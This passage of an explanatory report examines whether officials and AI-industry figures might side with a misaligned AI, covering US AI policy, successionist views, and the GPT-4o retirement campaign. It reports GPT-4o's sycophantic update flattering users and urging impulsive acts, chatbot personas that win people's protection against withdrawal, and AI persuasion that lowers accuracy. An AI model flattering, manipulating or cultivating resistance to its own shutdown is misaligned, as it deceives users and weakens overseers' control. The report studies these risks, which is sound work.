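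Trump went further on December 11, 2025. His order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that 50 different sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups, that some states were forcing ideological bias into models, and that the country was in a race with its adversaries. His example of bias was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he thought might make models produce false results. He gave out the work as follows:

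| Who | Deadline | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | 30 days | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws |
| Secretary of Commerce | 90 days | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and make states on it ineligible for some federal broadband money |
| Head of the Federal Trade Commission | 90 days | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that make a model alter truthful answers |
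| Head of the Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the list | Start considering a national disclosure standard that would replace state ones |
| Sacks and Kratsios | None | Draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws |

Sacks's position appears in every row because Trump wanted everyone else listed to consult him. The proposed law had to preserve state rules on child safety, data centres and state government purchases. Trump didn't give the same protection to laws about catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and a company could try to challenge SB 53 on those grounds.

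Officials who sided with a misaligned AI would want the power to override state laws. In December 2025 Trump's power to do this was still weak, because a president can't repeal a state law with an executive order. He depended on judges, agencies and a Congress that had already refused him once.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks had a low opinion of people who warned about AI, and in August 2025 he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His main reason, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), was that five American companies were competing closely, so no single model was about to dominate. He allowed that this could change.

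By November 2025, Sacks had claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations that study AI risk or campaign about it, and traced more than $1 billion of their money to a handful of donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

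Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, replied that much of its work promotes scientific progress, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of AI's risks. Matthew Adelstein, who writes the blog Bentham's Bulldog, told Roytburg that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt claimed. He added that a serious risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

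The donors did spend the money, and it is reasonable to ask what it paid for. But Adelstein's other point is harder for Sacks to answer: most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, the public would probably share their main worry. The poll is also weak evidence for Sacks's claim, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend in each country.

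Sacks also made an accusation against the companies. That month he appeared with Andreessen on an a16z podcast episode, *David Sacks* (2025), billed in its summary as exposing a "regulatory capture playbook" at certain AI firms. So the White House and the forum writers both feared that the wrong people would take over AI regulation, though they had different people in mind. Sacks's version mattered in practice because an adviser who sees safety warnings as paid propaganda is likely to discount the next one, even if it is true.

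### The dispute over Sacks's investments

Federal officials need a waiver to take part in decisions that affect their own holdings. When Sacks got the job, Lai and Lowenkron expected him to stay out of such decisions, but the government gave him waivers. Critics quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) said the waivers gave him "carte blanche" to shape policy while he kept hundreds of technology investments.

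On November 30, 2025, five *New York Times* reporters published an investigation of David Sacks headlined "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". According to Briefly's *NYT piece on David Sacks provokes wave of ire*, they argued that Sacks's policies directly affected his investments and that his public filings didn't fully show what he had sold. Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist and now a fierce critic of Silicon Valley, told the paper that Sacks was a perfect example of the problem. Sacks's spokesperson denied any conflict of interest and said that Sacks "wants the entire American tech stack to win", a line that emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025) quotes with some sarcasm. Friends of his in the technology business were furious with the paper.

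The reply and the accusation can both be true. Someone who owns stakes in hundreds of technology companies, and who sincerely wants all technology companies to do well, will give the same advice whether he acts from financial interest or conviction, so it is nearly impossible to establish his motives from his decisions. Vance's question about incumbents, whether a policy is for the public or for the people asking for it, therefore applies to deregulation too.

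### Sacks leaves, and the government starts to hold back models

On March 26, 2026, Sacks announced that he was leaving the AI post. Reuters reported that he had used up his time as a special government employee. He would now co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council can make recommendations on any technology but can't enforce them. The Daily Signal lists Kratsios as the other co-chair and Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the members.

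The Verge headlined its account "How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House". The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, warned readers that he would continue to shape policy among friends. The new post added little to his role, since Fortune (2024) had reported in December 2024 that he would lead the council.

His successors began to worry about what new AI models could do. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls Vance's speech in Paris and reports that a new frontier model had made officials reconsider their views. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became concerned about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system, and found Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, willing to listen. Neither Bessent nor Wiles had worked much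 on AI before.

By May, officials had drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the draft called on developers to submit certain frontier models to the government at least 90 days before release. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary. Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign the order on May 21, but called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already on their way. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026), he told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker".

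Accounts differ about who changed Trump's mind. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, attribute the reversal to a last-minute intervention by Sacks. Kahn (2026) also gives Zuckerberg a key role, and SiliconANGLE lists Elon Musk among the opponents, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. The sources in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also mention a conversation with Sacks, but their main explanation is that Trump "just hates regulation", which would mean he needed little persuading.

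Three weeks later the government went much further than the order it had dropped. Amazon raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, then sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, and the company took its Fable and Mythos models offline. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. By the end of June, Anthropic had restored Mythos for limited use, and Lutnick was praising the company's cooperation.

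Sacks objected publicly, writing that Trump had promised to win the race by being pro-innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) sets out the case for his view. Two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity, so the delays might hold back only the American side. Some investors were also alarmed. Others in the industry said they could accept rules but not case-by-case decisions. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that companies would learn to game any benchmarks the government wrote into its rules.

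Sacks could still reach the president in May and may well have stopped an order, but within weeks he was complaining on social media about a policy he hadn't been able to prevent. Krishnan was due to leave by the end of June. Axios reported that their remaining ally inside the government was Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council.

Officials with no particular theory about AI became frightened of specific models and used whatever legal tools they had. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* goes too far in treating this as a humiliation for e/acc. Trump had just rejected a review scheme as too restrictive, and a Fortune headline that September described him as resisting calls for a slowdown.

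The result was a power to stop AI, which is the least dangerous kind of power for captured officials to hold. But Lutnick exercised it by letter, without published standards, which made it easy to use selectively against particular companies. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, openly disliked Anthropic, though the request to OpenAI suggests that a grudge was not the only motive. Officials also had fewer people who could check what the companies told them. The head of policy at the National Cyber Director's office was leaving, and his boss was fighting with Bessent over who should be in charge.

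### Whether any official has endorsed succession

Nothing in Trump's orders, the Action Plan's introduction or Vance's speech suggests that these officials want machines to replace humanity. Trump's January 2025 order lists human flourishing as one purpose of AI dominance. The Action Plan promises that AI will complement Americans' work rather than replace it.

These statements are weaker evidence than they look. When Vance said AI would never replace human beings, he was making a prediction about jobs, which he could have made without having any view on whether replacement would be good.

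Sacks called artificial general intelligence overhyped and, as Fortune (2025) reports, borrowed the investor Balaji Srinivasan's description of AI as "middle-to-middle", meaning that people still have to decide what they want at the start of a task and check the result at the end. The danger he did take seriously was censorship (Improve the News, *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*). His case for moving fast depended on machines not surpassing people any time soon, so he seems unlikely to join successionists like Sutton and Faggella, who expect machines to do so. He might also be slow to notice if he was wrong. An official with his views would be far more likely to help a misaligned AI through passivity, or because it deceived him, than out of conviction.

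Vance has taken the bigger risks more seriously in conversation than he did in Paris. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. The rulers of Tlaxcala similarly feared the Aztecs more than the Spanish. A vice president who reasons this way might leave a suspicious American system running because the alternative was a Chinese one, even though he doesn't want machines to rule.

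The e/acc movement had a marginal connection to the administration through Jim O'Neill. He had taken notice of the movement, and in 2025 he became deputy secretary of health, a job that had little to do with frontier AI.

Musk is the hardest case. Trump put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, a project to cut federal spending and staff, and he worked there until the end of May 2025 while running his AI company, xAI. Before he started, the lawyer Richard Schoenstein called this a "dangerous combination" in Fortune, because Musk could use the job to remove rules that hindered xAI.

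He has been comparing humanity to a "biological bootloader" for more than a decade, but his tone has changed. In 2014 he hoped that we weren't merely the boot loader for digital superintelligence, though he thought it increasingly likely. In the spring of 2025, while he still had his government job, he wrote that this increasingly appeared to be the case. He didn't welcome the prospect in either remark. He described it as a success only in the ambiguous 2026 post that Torres discusses, after he had left the government.

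Musk's other actions mostly suggest the opposite. He told Page that he was pro-human, signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2024 supported a California safety bill that most of his industry opposed. If he helped stop the order of May 2026, he had a commercial reason, because a 90-day wait would have applied to his own models. At most, the evidence shows that one man with a senior government role publicly expected machines to supersede us and later seemed to like the idea.

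The evidence about other governments is mainly their official positions. Britain, the European Union, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which calls for "human-centric" AI and warns of possible catastrophic harm. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, also from 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. The Emirates have gone furthest in bringing AI into government. In June 2025 their prime minister announced that an AI system would join the cabinet in January 2026 as an advisory member without a vote. Such declarations commit governments but reveal very little about what a particular minister, general or party official privately hopes for.

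## 2025 to mid-2026: how common successionist views are in the AI industry

In September 2025, Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building the "worthy successor" he calls for. Guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. Successionism therefore has an audience among people who build AI and people who advise officials, but it is much harder to establish how many of them agree with it.

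### The "Worthy Successor" symposium

Sigal Samuel described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella asked his guests to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, he thought we should consider letting it. The audience applauded loudly. This argument gives Faggella good reason to be selective about successors, because consciousness would not continue in an AI that felt nothing.

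Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, disagreed with the premise. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he told the room. Faggella called him brave for coming and said this was probably "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

That remark was a host's joke, and nobody took a count. Carson attended without agreeing, and a researcher from an AI company might have gone out of curiosity. Samuel could attend only if she quoted nobody by name except the keynote speakers, so her readers can't tell whether the guests from the companies were senior or which think tanks sent people.

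Samuel nevertheless concludes that the view is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential, partly because technology leaders have been friendly to e/acc. Garry Tan added the label to his profile and invested in Guillaume Verdon's hardware company, and Sam Altman once told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me". But neither man was endorsing the end of humanity. Altman was boasting about speed, and Tan may have invested simply because he wanted better hardware.

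### Andrew Critch's estimates

For a long time, there was little evidence for claims about how many AI researchers would accept human extinction. In June 2023, David Mathers asked Geoffrey Miller, in the comments on *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, for a source for the claim that a significant minority thought AI was worth it even if it killed us. Miller cited a few examples in a blog post and some e/acc supporters he had come across on Twitter.

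The figures people now quote are Andrew Critch's estimates, two of which appear in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. Critch estimates that about 5 percent of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival than humans, so we should embrace that and go extinct as most species do, and that about 10 percent are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be "morally superior to humans". Together, the two groups would make up about 10 to 15 percent of AI professionals, depending on how much they overlap.

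Critch had given a lower and vaguer figure in October 2024. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he wrote that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, seemed to feel okay with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive. If "hundreds" means 300, his range corresponds to 3 to 30 people.

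All of these figures are Critch's impressions, and they could be too high or too low. He has worked on the control of AI since 2012, and people may say more provocative things to someone known for that interest than to a pollster. He also thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that humanity won't survive AI, which could make him quicker to notice people who wouldn't mind that. But the view is taboo, so some people who hold it may have kept quiet even with him.

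He also uses "successionism" more broadly than most people do, to mean foreseeing that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that, for whatever reason. Some of the people he describes think of AIs as humanity's children, would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, are in love with a chatbot, or are angry at humanity for what it has done to the planet. He also includes people who care more about their own goals or their tribe's, whom he compares to tobacco companies, and people too fixed on a short-term aim to think about what follows. People in the last two groups needn't believe that machines *should* replace us.

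Critch worries about such small percentages because he expects a slow process he calls industrial dehumanization. If AI takes over mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, which can all serve machines, then machines could maintain and copy themselves without human customers. Healthcare, farming and education, which serve people, could wither. He puts the chance that this leads to extinction at 50 percent, on top of a 35 percent chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable systems. He thinks 1 to 10 percent of humanity would willingly tolerate the change and gain power from it until they died too.

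The AIs in this story could be perfectly obedient to owners who don't care enough about everyone else. Better methods for making AI follow instructions would therefore not prevent this outcome, and might make such owners more powerful.

As a remedy, Critch wants "regulatory capture on the part of humanity as a special interest group". Hospitals, farms and schools would grow rich enough from AI to lobby for rules that keep people alive, much as other industries lobby for subsidies. (Critch had founded a healthcare company, so he had a commercial interest in part of this. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he is now executive director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit announced in September 2026.) One advantage of the plan is that nobody has to identify the successionists. But it depends on the human industries staying strong enough to win political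 fights, and Critch expects AI to undermine that strength.

### What surveys of AI researchers measure

The surveys most often cited in arguments about AI and extinction don't measure how common successionist views are. Brauner, Korzekwa and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 people with publications at leading AI venues when AI would reach various milestones and what its effects would be. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but this forecast doesn't show whether respondents wanted that to happen.

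RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of the researchers in its survey were most worried about existential risk, which wasn't among the ten most common concerns. This is also a poor measure of how many would accept human extinction, because someone might not list it if they think it's impossible, find bias and surveillance more pressing, or wouldn't much mind it.

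Estimates of the danger can mislead in the opposite direction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a panic in September of that year, after a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, led millions of people to discover that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or higher. Continuing to work on AI despite such an estimate doesn't show that a researcher accepts extinction. Many would say that someone else will build the technology if they don't, and that they can make it safer. Similarly, a surgeon who thinks a patient has a 10 percent chance of dying doesn't want the patient to die, although the surgeon, unlike the researchers, has the consent of the person at risk.

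A good survey should describe how humans would be replaced and by what. Shiller's gradual, voluntary extinction is very different from a massacre, and someone might accept a conscious successor but not an unconscious one. The survey should also include a practical question, such as whether the respondent would shut down a system that was about to take over.

Respondents would have to trust that nobody could trace their answers, and an old survey technique addresses this. Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 5 percent really agree, about 52.5 percent will say yes, because half say it automatically and 5 percent of the others mean it. Researchers can calculate the 5 percent from that total without knowing what any individual believes. With 2,778 respondents, the margin of error would be about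 3.7 percentage points either way, compared with 0.8 for a direct question. That would still be precise enough to tell 1 percent from 10 percent, which Critch's conversations cannot do.

### Sutton, Lanier, Druggan and Thiel

In his 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, the author David A. Price grouped Larry Page with Sutton and called such people the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Price had been used to dividing the AI world into optimists, who thought the machines could be controlled, and doomers, who wanted to stop AI development. Then he met people who thought the machines might replace humans and saw no problem with that.

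His main example was Sutton, who asked him whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. In a passage that Slashdot reproduces, Sutton said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that extinction would be OK if it were "really true that we were holding the universe back" from being the best it could be. That condition leaves open how anyone would find out whether it was true. And although parents have no off switch for their children, societies do restrain grown children who start killing people, regardless of whether the killing might have some benefit.

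Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, points out that Sutton, though revered, doesn't run a large technology company or design its models. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers complain at dinners and parties that some people, especially parents, are too attached to the human species, as though infected by a "mind virus". He thought that few people held this view, but that they were "positioned in stations of great influence".

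Lanier's "few" and Critch's 1 to 10 percent are compatible, but they don't strongly confirm each other, because both men may have heard from the same people. Lanier also didn't say who held the influential positions. His remark is hearsay, but it is the most direct evidence here that successionism has reached people in charge.

The best-documented case is that of Michael Druggan, a much less powerful figure who worked at Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 he was defending the idea of a worthy successor on X. When another user said, "I would prefer my child to live", he replied, "Selfish tbh". Within days he had left the company. Tech Issues Today reports that xAI fired him. In his announcement, Druggan attributed his departure to his posts about his "stance on AI philosophy".

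AI Frontiers presents Druggan as an accelerationist and suggests that others like him keep quiet because companies fear the publicity. But his recorded argument was moral. He wrote that beings other than humans can matter morally, and that "we don't want bad things to happen to humans for no reason". This is closer to Faggella's position than to a belief in survival of the fittest. The episode suggests that a company may part with someone who defends successionism in public, so the lack of similar posts on X is poor evidence that Druggan was the only one with such views.

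Peter Thiel is far more influential, but people have read too much into his remarks. He co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, and funded much of JD Vance's first Senate campaign. In June 2025, Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. Thiel said the question contained many others, and when Douthat asked again, he said yes. He added that he wanted people to change radically, and that transhumanists who hoped only to improve the body were aiming too low.

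If Thiel has a view about successors, it sounds like the hope Torres describes, of posthumans who are extensions of us. It's odd for anyone to hesitate over that question, and people were right to notice. But he didn't say that AI should replace humanity, and we can't infer from an awkward pause on a podcast what he would do about a dangerous AI.

Ginevra Davis's essay "The Silicon Man" starts from Musk's "bootloader" remarks of 2014 and 2025. It is the last essay in an anthology from Arena, a magazine about American technology, capital and industry. So the question of what comes after humans now interests readers who like the technology business, as well as its critics. The essay's inclusion shows that the topic is respectable, but it is weak evidence of what those readers think the answer is.

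### Kulveit's account of why the view spreads

In The Memetics of AI Successionism, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain why people come to hold successionist views, whether or not those views are true. Kulveit treats ideas somewhat like organisms that compete for space in people's minds. Many ideas spread because they help people predict things, such as the idea that dark clouds bring rain. But an idea may also spread because it relieves the discomfort of conflicting beliefs, even if it doesn't help people predict anything.

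An engineer who builds advanced AI may suspect that people couldn't stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own. He may also want to see himself as a hero, be on the right side of history and believe that the future will be good. He could resolve this conflict by resigning or by persuading himself that the danger isn't real. He could also decide that it would be good for machines to take over, which would let him keep his job and think well of himself without changing his forecast.

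Kulveit thinks successionism combines the older ideas that people are wicked, that AIs are our children, that the moral circle keeps widening, and that history has a direction, and that none of these would have spread so well in AI circles by itself. Kulveit also thinks chatbots spread milder versions, about partnership between humans and AI, because personas that claim to be conscious are good at getting people to protect them.

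Kulveit then lists replies to successionism, several of which are reasons to wait. Humans could become much wiser than they are, individually and even more so collectively, and a mature civilization that chose a successor after long thought would be doing something quite different from one that lost control in a race. Kulveit accuses successionists of switching between the easily defended claim that some kind of succession might someday be desirable and the claim that whatever succession happens if nobody prevents it will be good.

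Other objections to successionism concern how little we know. We don't understand consciousness, meaning or value well enough to be sure what we would be destroying, and much of what people value about human life is hard to put into an argument. An AI's persuasiveness also isn't proof of its wisdom. Some versions of ChatGPT's 4o model have already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, and hardly anyone would want that model to run the future. Kulveit adds that we should be suspicious of anyone who claims to know where history is heading, since genocidal movements have claimed the same.

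The remaining replies are about legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the world, so successionists would have to use force or trickery. People alive now also have no right to decide this for everyone who might live later, or to throw away what earlier generations struggled to pass on. Only some of these objections apply to Shiller's voluntary version of extinction, but all of them apply to the massacre Sutton imagines.

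Kulveit's explanation is plausible but loose. Readers of the essay objected that the same kind of argument could explain away nearly any belief. For example, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy believing in AI doom because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret, but this doesn't show that AI is safe. Kulveit answered that successionism needs a special explanation because it isn't useful for predicting anything and almost no philosophers endorse it. The point about philosophers is fair, though Shiller published his defence of replacement in a philosophy journal.

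Some successionists may never have felt the distress that the view supposedly relieves. They assume that new technology turns out well, as it mostly has, and don't dwell on the alternative. One reader who defended succession didn't work in AI and so had no career to justify. The reader argued that people will sooner or later discover some easy way to destroy themselves, with or without AI, and that an AI would at least leave something intelligent behind. Moravec, too, wrote decades before anyone at an AI company had to live with a 20 percent estimate. Kulveit's account fits the spread of successionism since about 2022 better than its origins.

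Adding two questions to the coin-toss survey could test Kulveit's explanation. If he is right, acceptance of extinction should be most common among people who both work on advanced AI and think it very dangerous, and less common among equally worried people in other jobs. If the arguments alone persuade people, their jobs shouldn't make much difference.

### The charge that utilitarians are an "insider threat"

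AI Frontiers goes further than Samuel or Price by arguing that utilitarians are the successionists to worry about, and it calls their influence on AI companies an "insider threat" to the American public. Its moral premise is Shulman and Bostrom's point that a strict utilitarian would give everything to super-beneficiaries.

AI Frontiers lists ties between AI companies and effective altruism to show that this matters in practice. Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organizations and now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on its models' personality, used to be married to Will MacAskill, another of the movement's founders. Effective altruists also hold leading alignment jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind.

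These facts about houses, marriages and jobs show that the people concerned move in the same circles, but not that they are strict utilitarians. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. Its statistical evidence is also weak. It says that utilitarian logic seems more common among AI leaders, but supports this with Critch's 10 percent figure, which is an estimate for AI professionals in general. That figure also includes anyone who thinks AI will be morally better than us, and people can believe that without being utilitarians.

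David Sacks, who has talked of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", accused rich effective altruists of frightening the public about AI. Ten months later, AI Frontiers accused people from the same movement of being too willing to risk extinction. Each description might fit some effective altruists, but it is hard to see how both could be true of the whole movement.

The argument is stronger when applied to a particular dilemma. Suppose the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge permanently. A utilitarian at an AI company might think that AIs with the right values would govern better, and that permanent human rule would deprive the universe of an immense amount of happiness. He could release the system because he thought the risk was worth taking, even if he didn't want anyone to die.

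How worrying this is depends on whether the limits are permanent. If a good future could last a billion years, waiting ten years for a safer AI would take up one hundred-millionth of it. A utilitarian should accept that delay if it improves the odds of a good outcome by even slightly more than that. Most utilitarians should therefore be very patient about a pause. This argument doesn't apply to a permanent ban, so the concern in AI Frontiers is reasonable in that case.

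A misaligned AI would normally be bad by utilitarian standards too, since it might produce no wellbeing. Utilitarians would probably side with it only if they wrongly believed that it was conscious and shared their values. In that case, the way to change their minds is to show them evidence about its consciousness and values.

AI Frontiers suggests that once AI can do most of the research needed to build AI, companies will depend less on talented employees, and it may then make good sense for the US government to "block the influence of utilitarian insider threats within AI companies". Meanwhile, developers could teach AIs a more ordinary morality. AI Frontiers favours a theory called Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are, so parents may put their own children before strangers. A utilitarian could accept this about parents and still ask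 who counts as connected, since someone who works with an AI all day may be more closely connected to it than to most of humanity.

The larger difficulty is that this would give officials the power to decide who is a utilitarian. Nearly everyone cares about wellbeing to some extent, and a person with something to hide could deny the label. In the United States, an order to remove people for their moral philosophy would also invite a First Amendment challenge.

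The same power would be very useful to a misaligned AI if the official holding it had sided with the AI or been fooled by it. According to AI Frontiers itself, effective altruists lead much of the alignment work at the big companies. The official could call them extremists and remove the staff most likely to catch the AI. The timing makes this worse, because the government would step in just when AI was replacing human researchers who might otherwise have refused to go along. Forethought's report on coups warns about this loss of people who can refuse.

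Companies can protect themselves without asking employees about their philosophical views, by requiring two people to release a dangerous model. Suppose twenty employees could each release one alone, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being willing to. The chance that at least one of them is willing is 18 percent. At 10 percent each, it is 88 percent. These figures overstate the danger if they come from Critch's range, since most people who express indifference to extinction in conversation wouldn't do anything to cause it. If releasing the model takes two people, the chance that at least two are willing is 1.7 percent in the first case and 61 percent in the second, and they would still have to find each other. A two-person rule would also stop an employee with ordinary philosophical views who had been bribed or blackmailed.

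## 2025 and 2026: incidents and experiments in which people side with or defer to an AI

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, until then the standard model in ChatGPT. Thousands of people protested, and OpenAI responded by restoring it within days. The protesters had lost a companion, a tool they worked with or a choice they had paid for, and they didn't argue that AI should succeed humanity. An official with similar feelings about an AI could protect it without sharing Sutton's or Faggella's philosophy. There is less evidence about whether officials behave this way, and most of it is more reassuring.

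### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o had already caused trouble that spring, when OpenAI released an update on April 24 and 25 that made the model far too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began fully reverting to the previous version on April 28.

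Automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". One suspected cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which meant that OpenAI had relied on user approval partly to train the model and again when deciding whether to release it.

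The people in charge at OpenAI could have held the update back, and experienced colleagues had warned them, but they trusted evidence distorted by the flaw itself. Nobody at the company set out to protect a misaligned AI. Of the four ways an authority could come to side with an AI, this case is closest to deception, although nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to deceive anyone.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X over nine days that month. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it, mostly for work, and about 6 percent did both. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Other people mainly resented losing the right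 to choose which model they used. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o as an option.

Those percentages describe the campaign's posts, not ChatGPT's users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and 59 percent of the posts fitted none of the researchers' categories. Lai also warns that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief or anger.

The argument lasted for months. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in November an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign and sorted them with the help of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family.

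OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had missed. This time the company did not reverse its decision, and it removed GPT-4o on February 13. The protests had delayed the retirement by about six months. Such a delay does little harm when the model is a chatbot that flatters people, but it could matter a great deal with a dangerous system.

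*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem. This can happen without the model planning it. If companies retire the models that few people miss and keep the ones that people fight for, the most lovable models will last longest, whether or not they are the safest. The paper also treats the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities, which is too dismissive of some campaigners. One made the practical complaint to OpenAI that losing a creative partner without notice was a huge blow to their business.

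The case is limited evidence about whether people would side with a misaligned AI. Most of the campaigners had no reason to think that GPT-4o was dangerous, and they weren't defending the April update, which had lasted only a few days. They were customers with no public duties. OpenAI's leaders did have authority over the model, but they gave way to paying users over a product that was cheap to keep. The case gives little reason to conclude that a minister who likes a chatbot would protect it after safety inspectors had called it a threat.

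### How far an AI can change people's minds

Persuasion can work within minutes, while attachment takes longer to grow. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with an AI for about nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

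The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points on average, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although researchers believe both are much larger models. The model with the most devoted following was therefore also unusually persuasive, but nobody has shown that the two are connected. When the researchers contacted participants a month after an earlier round, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. They also found that methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

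These results don't show whether a skilled person would have done as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They recruited human persuaders of increasing skill, gave most of them time to prepare, and offered the best ones prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

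| Persuader | Number | Average shift, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | | about 12.9 |

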